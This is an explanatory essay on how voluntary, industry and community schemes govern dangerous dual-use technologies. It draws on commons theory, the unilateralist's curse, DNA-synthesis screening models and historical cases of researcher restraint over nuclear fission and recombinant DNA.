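# Decentralised and community-based governance of dangerous dual-use technologies and its track record

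## What decentralised governance is and how its success can be judged

Dual-use technology is knowledge, material or tools that have legitimate uses and can also cause serious harm. Governments control some of it through laws and treaties. Scientists, companies, hackers, hobbyists and charities have also built their own controls, sometimes where no such laws exist. They have agreed not to do certain experiments, vetted their customers, paid outsiders to break into their products and watched for dangerous activity. In decentralised governance, several independent bodies like these supply the rules, checks or sanctions, and none of them commands the rest. Centralised regulation, by contrast, means binding rules that a state or treaty body makes and enforces.

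### What counts as dual use

The oldest example comes from nuclear physics, where the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it further for a bomb. In biology, *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security* cites the controversy over H5N1 bird flu, in which researchers altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The work could help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone make one. In software, the AI company Anthropic has described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that finds and exploits security flaws without human help. Its researchers used the model to discover better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though neither attack affects systems now in use. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws or help intruders exploit them.

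Definitions of dual-use technology vary in breadth. European Union law, as EUR-Lex summarises it, covers items with both civil and military uses. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compare this with definitions based on the user and the setting, including one that covers accidents. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, also prefer a broad definition, since armed groups have already turned commercial drones and free flight software into weapons. Sam Weiss Evans takes the broadest view, arguing in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that any research can do harm and that lists of known dangers will miss new ones. This objection matters in practice because most export controls and laboratory rules rely on lists.

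Some of these technologies are much easier to govern than others. In *Concluding Observations*, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest, information technology as the hardest and biology in between. Around 2015, when Harris was writing, fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the export-control list for biology covered more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and some fifteen billion devices were connected to the internet. A regulator can watch the plants in fifteen countries but can't inspect fifteen billion devices, which is one reason private schemes have grown up mostly around software and biology.

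### Central rules and five alternatives

The nuclear regime is the standard model of central control. States accept legal limits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance, a pairing that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls "hard law". By contrast, the National Academies point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, has no formal means of verifying compliance or responding to violations.

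Voluntary restraint is an agreement among researchers or firms not to do or publish something that the law allows. The best-known case is the pause on some gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975. The people doing the work set the limits themselves, based on their own knowledge of it. Anyone who breaks the agreement faces the disapproval of colleagues, and possibly of journals and funders.

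In an industry consortium, firms in the same industry set safety rules for themselves. They draw on what they know about their products and customers, and they can expel a member or refuse to do business with it. Harris cites nuclear power plant exporters and two synthetic-biology associations whose members agreed to screen orders.

Competitive red-teaming uses contests or rewards to recruit outsiders to find weaknesses in a system so that its owner can fix them. The testers have only the access that the owner grants or the public already has. The owner decides whether to fix the weaknesses, and the testers themselves can penalise inaction only by publishing what they found.

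Distributed monitoring replaces a single official inspectorate with many independent observers, such as seismologists outside government who record an underground nuclear test. They rely on openly observable evidence such as ground tremors, satellite images and network traffic. The only penalty they can impose is exposure, and any further penalty has to come from a government or a customer.

In civil-society review, citizens, charities or independent experts assess a project or company over which they have no legal power. The reviewers depend on published documents and on what the organisation agrees to show them. They can withhold approval, campaign and embarrass the organisation.

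Real cases do not always fit these categories. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened efforts by the US National Security Agency to slow AI companies' work on encryption to a secret regulatory regime. The agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (Barrett, 2026). If a company holds back research because an intelligence agency privately asked it to, no law compels it, but it would be hard to credit the result to self-governance. Assessments of any voluntary scheme should therefore consider who was behind it.

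### Three tasks

The legal scholar Julia Black offers a way to compare such different arrangements. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, Black (2002) defines regulation as "the sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" for an intended outcome, without specifying who must make the attempt. Black also draws on an older idea from control theory, that any system of control has to set standards, gather information and modify behaviour. A thermostat has a target temperature, a thermometer and a switch, and it fails if any of these is missing. For a dangerous technology, the three tasks are setting rules, detecting breaches and making someone stop.

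Applied to the five models, this gives roughly the following picture of what each can do without help.

| Model | Set rules | Detect breaches | Make someone stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised regulation | Yes | Yes, if it has inspectors and enough technical knowledge | Yes, within its jurisdiction |
| Voluntary restraint | Yes, for those who agree | Weakly; colleagues notice what becomes visible | No, beyond social pressure |
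| Industry consortium | Yes, for members | Partly, through audits and shared records | Members only, by expulsion or lost business |
| Competitive red-teaming | No; the organiser sets the scope | Yes, for flaws in systems open to testing | No |
| Distributed monitoring | No | Yes, where the activity leaves a visible trace | No |
| Civil-society review | It can propose standards | Partly, depending on access | No, beyond publicity |

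None of the five models can stop a determined outsider. Red-teaming and monitoring mainly detect problems, and their findings are useful only if someone else has the power and the will to act on them. A fair judgement of a bug bounty therefore has to include the company that receives the reports. The models can also complement one another, and an apparent failure of one may be a failure of the body it was supposed to inform.

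### Arguments for and against

Political scientists have studied private rule-making most closely in labour and environmental standards. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, found several advantages there. Private bodies can start a scheme quickly because they need no treaty, and ease of entry encourages experiment. Firms are closer to production than officials are and can adapt standards as circumstances change. Their rules can apply along a supply chain across borders, where a national inspector has no authority. When several schemes run at once, an industry that captures one has not captured the whole system.

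Distrust of states is a further argument for decentralised governance, and it has some force here because governments are among the heaviest users of dual-use technology. Harris cites the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges in Iran's enrichment programme, and the unwillingness of the United States and other countries to give up cyber weapons. A state that wants to keep a capability is poorly placed to guard against it. State rules can also fail for other reasons, which Black groups into crude instruments, missing knowledge, poor implementation and weak motivation among regulators or those they regulate. Black adds that critics often caricature state regulation, and that how well it works is an empirical question.

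Knowing how a technology works is a different skill from knowing how someone might abuse it, which weakens the argument from expertise. Evans recounts how researchers at a drug-discovery company reversed an AI model they had built to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. No official list of chemicals could have covered them all, which supports relying on the people who understand the tool. But the researchers had never considered this misuse until a security conference invited them to speak about it.

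The main objections are that decentralised governance lacks a public mandate, cannot compel compliance and has incomplete coverage. Nobody elected a trade association or a campaign group to decide what risks the public should bear. Abbott and Snidal observe that firms must attend to profit and that campaigners may favour policies that please donors or vocal activists. The lack of compulsion is the clearest weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of ways to govern AI models while they are running, rated industry self-regulation the weakest of four political settings. It concluded that verification in particular could not rely on voluntary governance alone, because someone independent has to vouch for firms' claims. This is expert judgement rather than the result of a trial, but the same reasoning would apply to a laboratory or a chemical supplier.

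Finally, governance schemes tend to concentrate on firms that attract publicity. In Abbott and Snidal's account, clothing brands with reputations to protect attracted several overlapping schemes, while makers of plain hardware were largely left out. Firms that faced several schemes could choose the most lenient. Uneven coverage does less damage in labour standards, where each factory that improves is a gain, than in the control of pathogens or weapon components, where a buyer may need only one careless supplier.

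### Five tests of success

These arguments suggest what to measure.

- Coverage is the share of relevant actors that a scheme reaches.
- Detection is the share of breaches or flaws that it finds.
- Correction is the share of those findings that lead someone to stop or to make a repair, and how long that takes.
- Durability is whether the scheme survives competition, boredom and the departure of its founders.
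- Cost includes money and staff time, and also the useful research it delays, the honest customers it turns away and any harm from publishing a weakness.

The share of breaches a scheme corrects is the product of its coverage, detection rate and correction rate. If a scheme reaches 80% of suppliers, detects half of the breaches among them and corrects half of those it detects, it corrects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of all breaches. This is an overestimate, because it assumes that breaches are spread evenly across suppliers, and a person with bad intentions will look for suppliers outside the scheme.

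Coglianese, in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, advises evaluators to measure the ultimate problem that a rule was meant to solve. That is good advice for road deaths or air pollution, but catastrophes are too rare to judge governance by counting them. A statistical rule from medicine shows how large a risk can remain after a long period without one. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who boasted of operations without complications. Fifty years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 6% a year, and at 6% a year a catastrophe in the next fifty years would be about 95% likely.

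A clean record is weak evidence that a scheme works. Suppose a scheme halves the yearly risk of an incident from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of fifty years without an incident is then 78% with the scheme and 61% without it. Fifty such years should make a neutral observer only slightly more confident that the scheme works, even though halving the risk would be a great achievement.

A count of zero may also mean that nobody was looking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that no one can observe the extinction of their own species, so survival to date is a misleading guide to the risk of extinction. This selection effect hardly applies to a laboratory leak or a power cut, because plenty of people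 would be left to record it.

### The missing comparison

Judging a measured result requires a comparison. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000) compares a treaty's result with what would have happened without it and with the best collective result available. The score is (actual − no regime) ÷ (best − no regime), where 0 means the treaty had no effect and 1 means it achieved the best available result. Two European treaties on cross-border air pollution scored above 0 but well below 1.

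A third reference point for a voluntary scheme is what regulation would have achieved. Suppliers who receive 100 dangerous requests might refuse 20 without a scheme and 60 with one, when ideally they would refuse all 100. The scheme adds 40 refusals out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.5. It looks second best next to a law that would have led to 70 refusals (a score of 0.63), but successful next to a badly enforced law that would have led to 45 (0.31).

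In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz warned against comparing flawed institutions with ideal ones, which he called the "nirvana" approach, and argued for comparing real alternatives instead (Conversable Economist blog, 2021). Critics of self-governance should therefore compare it with government inspectorates as they are actually funded and staffed, and its supporters should not compare volunteers at their best with officials at their worst.

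It is hard to compare a voluntary scheme with a law that was never passed, because nobody can observe that law's effects and because voluntary schemes and regulation influence each other. Fear of regulation can keep participants in a voluntary scheme, in which case the state deserves part of the credit. Abbott and Snidal also describe firms that adopted largely symbolic codes to head off binding rules. If such a code succeeds, any assessment of it should count the loss of the protection those rules would have provided.

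### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can predict where independent action should work, and therefore which failures to expect. Historical cases show that a group held back, for how long, and what ended the agreement, but they are weaker evidence of whether its members would have held back without it.

Covert tests, in which an authorised tester tries to obtain something restricted, come closest to measuring detection directly, because the tester knows how many dangerous requests were made. However, each test measures detection of only one method at one time. Statistical comparisons of firms inside and outside a scheme can estimate the effect of membership, provided the analyst can account for firms choosing whether to join.

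Records of software flaws are dated, which makes them good evidence on correction, but they omit unreported flaws. Public contests show how much effort it takes to break a system under the contest's rules, which a real attacker need not follow. Where independent monitors and officials observed the same event, their records can be checked against each other. Case reports on citizen review can show that a project changed after reviewers objected, but only occasionally that the objections caused the change. Surveys and platform data are often the only way to estimate coverage among amateurs, though the people with the most to hide are the least likely to answer surveys.

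## What theory predicts about when many independent actors can govern a danger

The best-developed theory of governance without a central authority comes from the study of fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. He concluded that only private ownership or state coercion could save such a resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases in which users had managed without either, some for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the disagreement to Hardin's assumption that anyone could graze the pasture, whereas most real commons belong to a known group who make rules and watch one another.

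### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom and her colleagues studied self-government in the field and in the laboratory. They compiled records of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that those run by farmers were generally in better repair, shared water more evenly and produced more rice than those run by the government. In laboratory games, groups of eight people decided how much to draw from a shared fund. Groups that could not talk overdrew it badly. Groups that could talk, and that chose to set up their own system of fines, earned about 90% of the best possible return.

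No specific rule worked everywhere, but the groups that lasted shared eight broader features, which Ostrom called design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later analysed more than 100 studies that had tested these principles, and two-thirds supported them. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked how far the principles apply to worldwide resources and to the risks of new technologies.

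| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply, according to Stern? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No | The resource and its users are worldwide |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | Writing rules that anyone could enforce worldwide |
| Most users help to make the rules | Yes | The group is huge, and those who gain are often not those who lose |
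| Monitors answer to the users | Yes | Monitors need independence from the people they watch |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Yes | Little authority over people in other jurisdictions |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | The parties share no political system, and some are not yet born |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | Yes | Users may push costs onto outsiders |
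| Several nested layers of organisation | Yes | Users may push costs onto outsiders |

The clearest failure is in drawing boundaries around users. An irrigation group knows who draws its water, but nobody can list the people who might misuse a piece of software. Anyone can download and change the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, so its users will include people the developer never hears of. It is easier to draw a boundary around suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the number of companies that make gene-length DNA to order at roughly 200. The people running a scheme for those companies can know which ones belong to it, even though they can't know which customers are dangerous.

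Stern seems too optimistic about how well penalties would work for dual-use technology. Graduated penalties suit lapses in precaution much better than deliberate attacks. A fishing village can let a first offender off with a warning because the fish will recover, and light penalties also make sense for a laboratory that keeps sloppy records. They are no use against someone whose first offence is to release a pathogen.

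Dangerous technologies also differ from local commons in who gets hurt. A defining feature of local commons, according to Stern, is that the costs of overuse stay within the community of users, so the people with a reason to overfish also have a reason to stop. The victims of a laboratory leak or a stolen cyber weapon are mostly people outside the group that made the rules. Stern would therefore widen rule-making to include everyone with a stake in the outcome. The communities in Ostrom's cases also learned from experience, season by season, which is hardly possible with a catastrophe that has never happened.

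Monitoring carries over better, because people can watch a danger without controlling it. But Stern warns that heavy users are best placed to observe what is happening and also have a motive to under-report it. A monitoring body that depends on them for money or information is compromised. Nested organisation also carries over. A laboratory's safety committee, a national agency and an international body can each deal with what they see best, provided the higher levels stop the lower ones from passing their risks on to others.

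*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more hopeful. It argues that local and global commons have fundamentally the same logic, so similar principles make cooperation succeed at both levels. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation. This is persuasive for problems such as overfishing or carbon emissions, where damage builds up from many small contributions and each person who holds back does some good, but less so for a danger that a single actor can unleash.

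### Why firms leave precautions to others

Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it whether or not they helped provide it. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (Angle Journal, 2015) describes reducing technological risk as a global public good, which we should therefore expect to be in short supply. This is because people can free ride, benefiting from others' precautions without taking their own. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to underprovide such goods even when every member would be better off with them.

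DNA suppliers illustrate the problem. Screening an order means checking both the sequence and the customer, which costs money. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 to society for every £1 spent. A supplier that captured a tenth of that benefit would get back only 35p for each pound it spent, and a real supplier's share is surely far smaller. Screening can therefore lose money for every company that does it, even when the country as a whole gains. Companies that screen have repeatedly asked governments to make their competitors do the same.

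*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) argues that some firms cooperate anyway, mainly because they face the threat of regulation and share a reputation with the rest of their industry. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, investors also marked down the shares of other chemical companies. Large firms with the most to lose may find a scheme worth paying for even if smaller firms free ride on it.

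A scheme's own members can also undermine it. If membership reassures customers and courts, the firms with the worst records have the most to gain from joining, which economists call adverse selection. Once a firm has joined, the same reassurance gives it less reason to take care, which is called moral hazard. Lenox found signs of both in the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Lenox proposes checking on members and expelling those that fall short, because American antitrust law prevents members from punishing competitors that never joined.

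Expulsion works less well for dangerous materials than for pollution. It raises the members' average standard, but an expelled DNA supplier can still sell to anyone who wants to avoid the scheme.

### One wrong decision is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group can do too much harm even if its members are pure altruists, whereas free riding assumes self-interest. Suppose that ten laboratories could each carry out an experiment that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%.

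If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. To keep the overall risk at 5% with ten laboratories, each would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, so with four actors the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%.

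In this model, the group acts too often because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody is greedy, reckless or biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all of them had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than openness would. It may be too soon to say whether they were wrong. There is less doubt that the grazier Thomas Austin was wrong to release a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

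The obvious remedy is to share information, although sometimes the information is itself dangerous. Otherwise, people who know they are in this position can demand stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for a simple case, where the value of a project and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. An actor should go ahead only if the project's estimated value exceeds 0.54 when two actors could do it, and 1 when four could. Actors therefore need a rough idea of how many others could do the project, which they may not have in a secretive field.

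*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, objects that a habit of deferring to the group would have stopped many people we now admire, such as Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. The curse also works in reverse when any member can block a project. If ten people each have a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good experiment, together they will block about 40% of good experiments.

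How much restraint to ask for therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A delayed experiment can usually go ahead later, but nobody can take back a published recipe for a weapon. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it considers well-meaning individuals a minor part of that danger.

### Many pairs of eyes

The same formula gives a better result when the task is to find a flaw. Suppose five reviewers examine a product and each has a 30% chance of spotting a particular weakness. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one finds it about 83% of the time. Larger numbers make voluntary restraint harder and detection easier, because in both cases one person is enough to change the outcome. This is the basic argument for bug bounties and for monitoring by many independent observers.

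More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If each of the five has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, the chance of at least one false report is about 41%. This is tolerable where someone can check a report before acting on it. A software company can test a reported bug in an afternoon, but a laboratory that wrongly goes ahead with a dangerous experiment may be unable to undo the harm. A scheme that relies on many reviewers therefore needs somebody with the time and skill to sort through their reports.

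Both calculations assume independence, but real people share textbooks, tools and employers. Suppose that no reviewer has learned to look for half of all flaws, and that each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting any of the others. Each reviewer still finds 30% of flaws on average, but the chance that at least one of five reviewers finds a given flaw drops from 83% to 49%. Even a thousand such reviewers could not raise it above 50%, so recruiting one person with different training would do more good.

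Shared thinking has the opposite effect on restraint. If ten laboratories reason so alike that they always reach the same verdict, the chance that any of them wrongly goes ahead falls from 40% to 5%, although when they are wrong, all ten go ahead. A community with a strong common culture may therefore be good at holding back but poor at noticing what it has overlooked. Some people who replied to the forum essay saw this tension. One argued that pressure to conform destroys the variety of opinion that makes agreement informative, and suggested that people should think for themselves but act together.

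Extra reviewers can also change how everyone else behaves. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asks whether more guards might make a nuclear site less secure. A single fault may disable several guards at once, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of these three effects, including the shared fault. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such problems call for careful planning but do not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

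The arithmetic supports Bunn, at least on shirking. A lone reviewer who works hard has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. Five reviewers who rely on one another would do worse than that only if each one's chance fell below about 7%. A shared blind spot is a more serious worry, because adding people does not remove it.

### Coverage and repeated attempts

Someone seeking dangerous materials can choose among suppliers and try again after being blocked. Suppose that 80% of DNA suppliers screen their orders and that each screen catches 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being blocked (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who can place five such orders without consequences has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.72^5). If the first block ends the attempts, because the police arrest the attacker or the attacker gives up, the chance of success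 is only 28%.

What happens after a refusal can therefore matter more than how well suppliers screen. Even if the suppliers that screened never missed anything, 67% of attackers who could make five attempts without penalty would succeed by reaching a supplier that didn't screen.

The table gives the share of attackers who obtain the material within five orders, assuming as before that each screen catches 90%.

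| Suppliers that screen | Blocks have no consequences | Each block has a 50% chance of ending the attempt | First block ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 98% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 81% | 43% | 28% |
| 100% | 41% | 18% | 10% |

If blocked attackers can keep trying without consequences, raising coverage from 20% to 50% has almost no effect, but if the first block ends an attacker's attempts, each additional ten percentage points of coverage stops nine more of every 100 attackers, whatever the starting level.

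These figures overstate the protection the scheme provides, because an attacker need not choose suppliers at random. Someone who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen will succeed at the first attempt, even if 99% of the others screen. An attacker who has an even chance of identifying such a supplier, and otherwise picks at random, would succeed on a single order 64% of the time instead of 28%. The five attempts are also not independent, because a disguised order that fools one company's screening software will probably fool others that use the same software.

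### The Institute for Progress model

In June 2026, IFP published results from a more elaborate model of this problem, built with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert. The model follows a would-be attacker through a chain of steps and assigns a probability to each. Fear or the police may stop the attacker before they place an order. If not, the attacker may identify a supplier that does not screen, find one by luck or get past a screen that fails. A supplier that catches the order may report it, and an attacker who is still at large and willing can try again.

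In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, and security improved rapidly only once coverage passed 50–60%. The paper concludes that gradual voluntary adoption will not provide real security and governments need to make screening mandatory. Its goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It describes the 80% as "more of a target than a threshold" and says that 75% would be much safer than 30%.

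To explain why partial coverage can work, they compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. The analogy explains deterrence well, but it does not support the model's numbers. If 2% of cars have trackers, a thief who steals fifty cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one that is tracked. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need to succeed only once, and 2% coverage would rarely stop them. A stolen car is also proof of a crime, while a suspicious order may come from a scientist with a legitimate reason.

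Another assumption is that attackers do not know which suppliers screen. IFP's report accepts this and advises against publishing lists of companies that do. But secrecy conflicts with one of the main remedies for free riding, which in Lenox's account is to make members recognisable so that customers can reward them. The IFP report describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted a supplier that screened, to qualify for American research grants. If honest customers can find out which suppliers screen, attackers probably can too.

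Nobody has good data on how many attackers a refusal would deter or how often the police would catch one, so the model's results depend on judgement. Its authors share the model on request instead of publishing it in full, and they work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that supports screening projects. They may still be right, and the simple calculation in the table also shows little benefit from low coverage when attackers can keep trying. It shows a steady benefit when they can't, which suggests that better reporting to the police might help as much as another round of recruitment.

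Laws might not reach the 80% target either. By IFP's figures, about 69% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States, China and the European Union, so even perfect enforcement in all three would fall short unless some companies elsewhere screened voluntarily.

### The case against a single regulator

If each of ten laboratories has a 5% error rate and the most optimistic one decides for everyone, they will wrongly approve a dangerous experiment 40% of the time. A single regulator with the same error rate would do so only 5% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) illustrates the weakness of relying on one decision-maker with a deliberately silly example, a rule that the tallest person decides. The rule removes the group's excessive tendency to act, but does not protect against the tallest person's own errors and biases.

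A joint decision does better than either. If three independent judges each have a 5% error rate and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong approval is about 0.7%. Somebody must still make the outvoted judge comply, and the advantage disappears if all three tend to make the same mistakes. A single body is worse than several at finding flaws. If one reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a weakness, five such reviewers working independently have about an 83% chance that at least one of them will spot it.

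A single regulator gives firms only one target for capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Lenox notes that leading firms sometimes lobby for binding standards that keep cheaper competitors out. Abbott and Snidal observed that several schemes are harder to capture than one. This does not hold where firms can choose which scheme to answer to.

Central bodies can also be slow to learn. According to IFP, industry and advisory groups had asked governments for nearly two decades to specify which DNA sequences to control, but no government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary body, took on the job in 2024 and has since sorted more than 1.1 million sequences. It still needs a government to make its list binding. States struggle to agree on international rules early on, and by the time they do, companies have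 built their businesses around the existing rules and resist changing them.

Ostrom's alternative was polycentric governance, a system of several decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. In the 1970s Ostrom and colleagues studied policing in American cities, where reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. But the most efficient areas also had only a few crime laboratories and radio networks, which many departments shared. Governing a dangerous technology might similarly require many people to look for trouble and only a few bodies with the power to stop it.

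Adding a weak central rule to a working voluntary arrangement risks making the outcome worse. In an experiment in Colombia, villagers who depended on natural resources played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting a forest. Some could talk to one another but had no rule. Others had a rule that set the ideal amount of time, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round, and they took more from the forest than those who could only talk. Villagers who know each other are very different from competing companies, so the result may not apply to companies, but it gives reason to doubt that a poorly enforced law is better than none.

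## Historical cases of voluntary restraint by researchers

The unilateralist's curse suggests that researchers will rarely manage to hold back together, because one person who goes ahead can undo everyone else's restraint. Six well-known attempts since 1939 offer a rough test of that prediction. Their success depended partly on how many people could break the agreement, but also on whether anyone would notice a breach and whether a funder or government backed the agreement.

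### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realised that a bomb might be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for those neutrons, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who were making similar measurements at Columbia University, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* in March and asked the editor to delay publishing them.

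Joliot declined the proposal. His Paris team had already published its first evidence of neutrons in March, and in April it published an estimate that each split atom released 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes such refusals to physicists' desire for credit, which was surely part of the reason. But Joliot also replied that the proposal had come too late, because news of similar American work was already out. After the Paris team refused, the Columbia group published too.

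Dozens of laboratories could do these fission experiments, and physicists published about a hundred papers on fission before the end of 1939. Other physicists could see a breach of voluntary restraint as soon as the journal arrived, but no authority could punish it. By the end of April, Germany's education ministry had banned uranium exports and held a secret meeting on military uses of fission. It would be unfair to blame the Paris physicists for all of this, since the discovery of fission was itself public and many physicists could see its possible military uses.

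Under Szilard's second plan, authors would still submit their papers so that journals could record who had discovered what and when, but editors would hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee to review fission papers for the journals. The scheme needed only a few editors to cooperate instead of hundreds of authors, and it let authors keep credit for their discoveries.

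In June 1940, before the committee was in place, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. But papers on plutonium that Glenn Seaborg's group submitted in 1941 were not published until 1946. The arrangement remained voluntary for about two years, until the Manhattan Project took over the Allied work in June 1942 and officials began to control information, materials and staff.

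Restraint may have done the most good in the case of graphite. Fermi's group found in 1940 that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard talked Fermi out of publishing the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured higher absorption, probably because of impurities in his graphite, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered. Some German scientists suspected the impurities, and the army may have judged pure graphite too expensive.

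Withholding fission research also risked drawing attention to it. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed the Soviet government harder to take it seriously. The best-known appeal came from Georgy Flerov, who wrote to Stalin in 1942 about the silence. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the British bomb project since 1941, so the government would probably have learned of the danger anyway, but the missing papers gave Soviet scientists an argument they could make without access to those reports.

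### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a bacterium related to those in the human gut, but he dropped the idea after colleagues objected. By 1974 easier methods were spreading. Berg met David Baltimore and several others to discuss the risks, and Baltimore recalled of certain experiments that ["we didn't want to see them done at all"].

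In July 1974 Berg's group published an open letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would use bacteria to copy the DNA of animal viruses.

As far as anyone knows, the pause held for the seven months until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The techniques were new, and most of the people who could use them knew one another. Some also depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the first suitable carriers for foreign DNA, asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to do the riskiest experiments. A breach would probably have become known when the researcher tried to publish.

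The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most work could go ahead under precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. A scientist who ignored the guidelines risked losing a grant, but the NIH could only ask companies that took none of its money to comply.

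Competition to copy the insulin gene led a respected laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, to break the NIH guidelines within a year of their publication. In 1977 its researchers used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from a report in *Science*.

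Admirers regard Asilomar as a model of scientific responsibility. Researchers gave up a lead in a fast-moving field before anyone had been hurt, and their rules were strict at first and looser later. The case for relaxing them gained support in 1979, when researchers found that mice did not catch a mouse virus from bacteria that carried its DNA. On this view, the people who understood the technique best acted years before a legislature could have.

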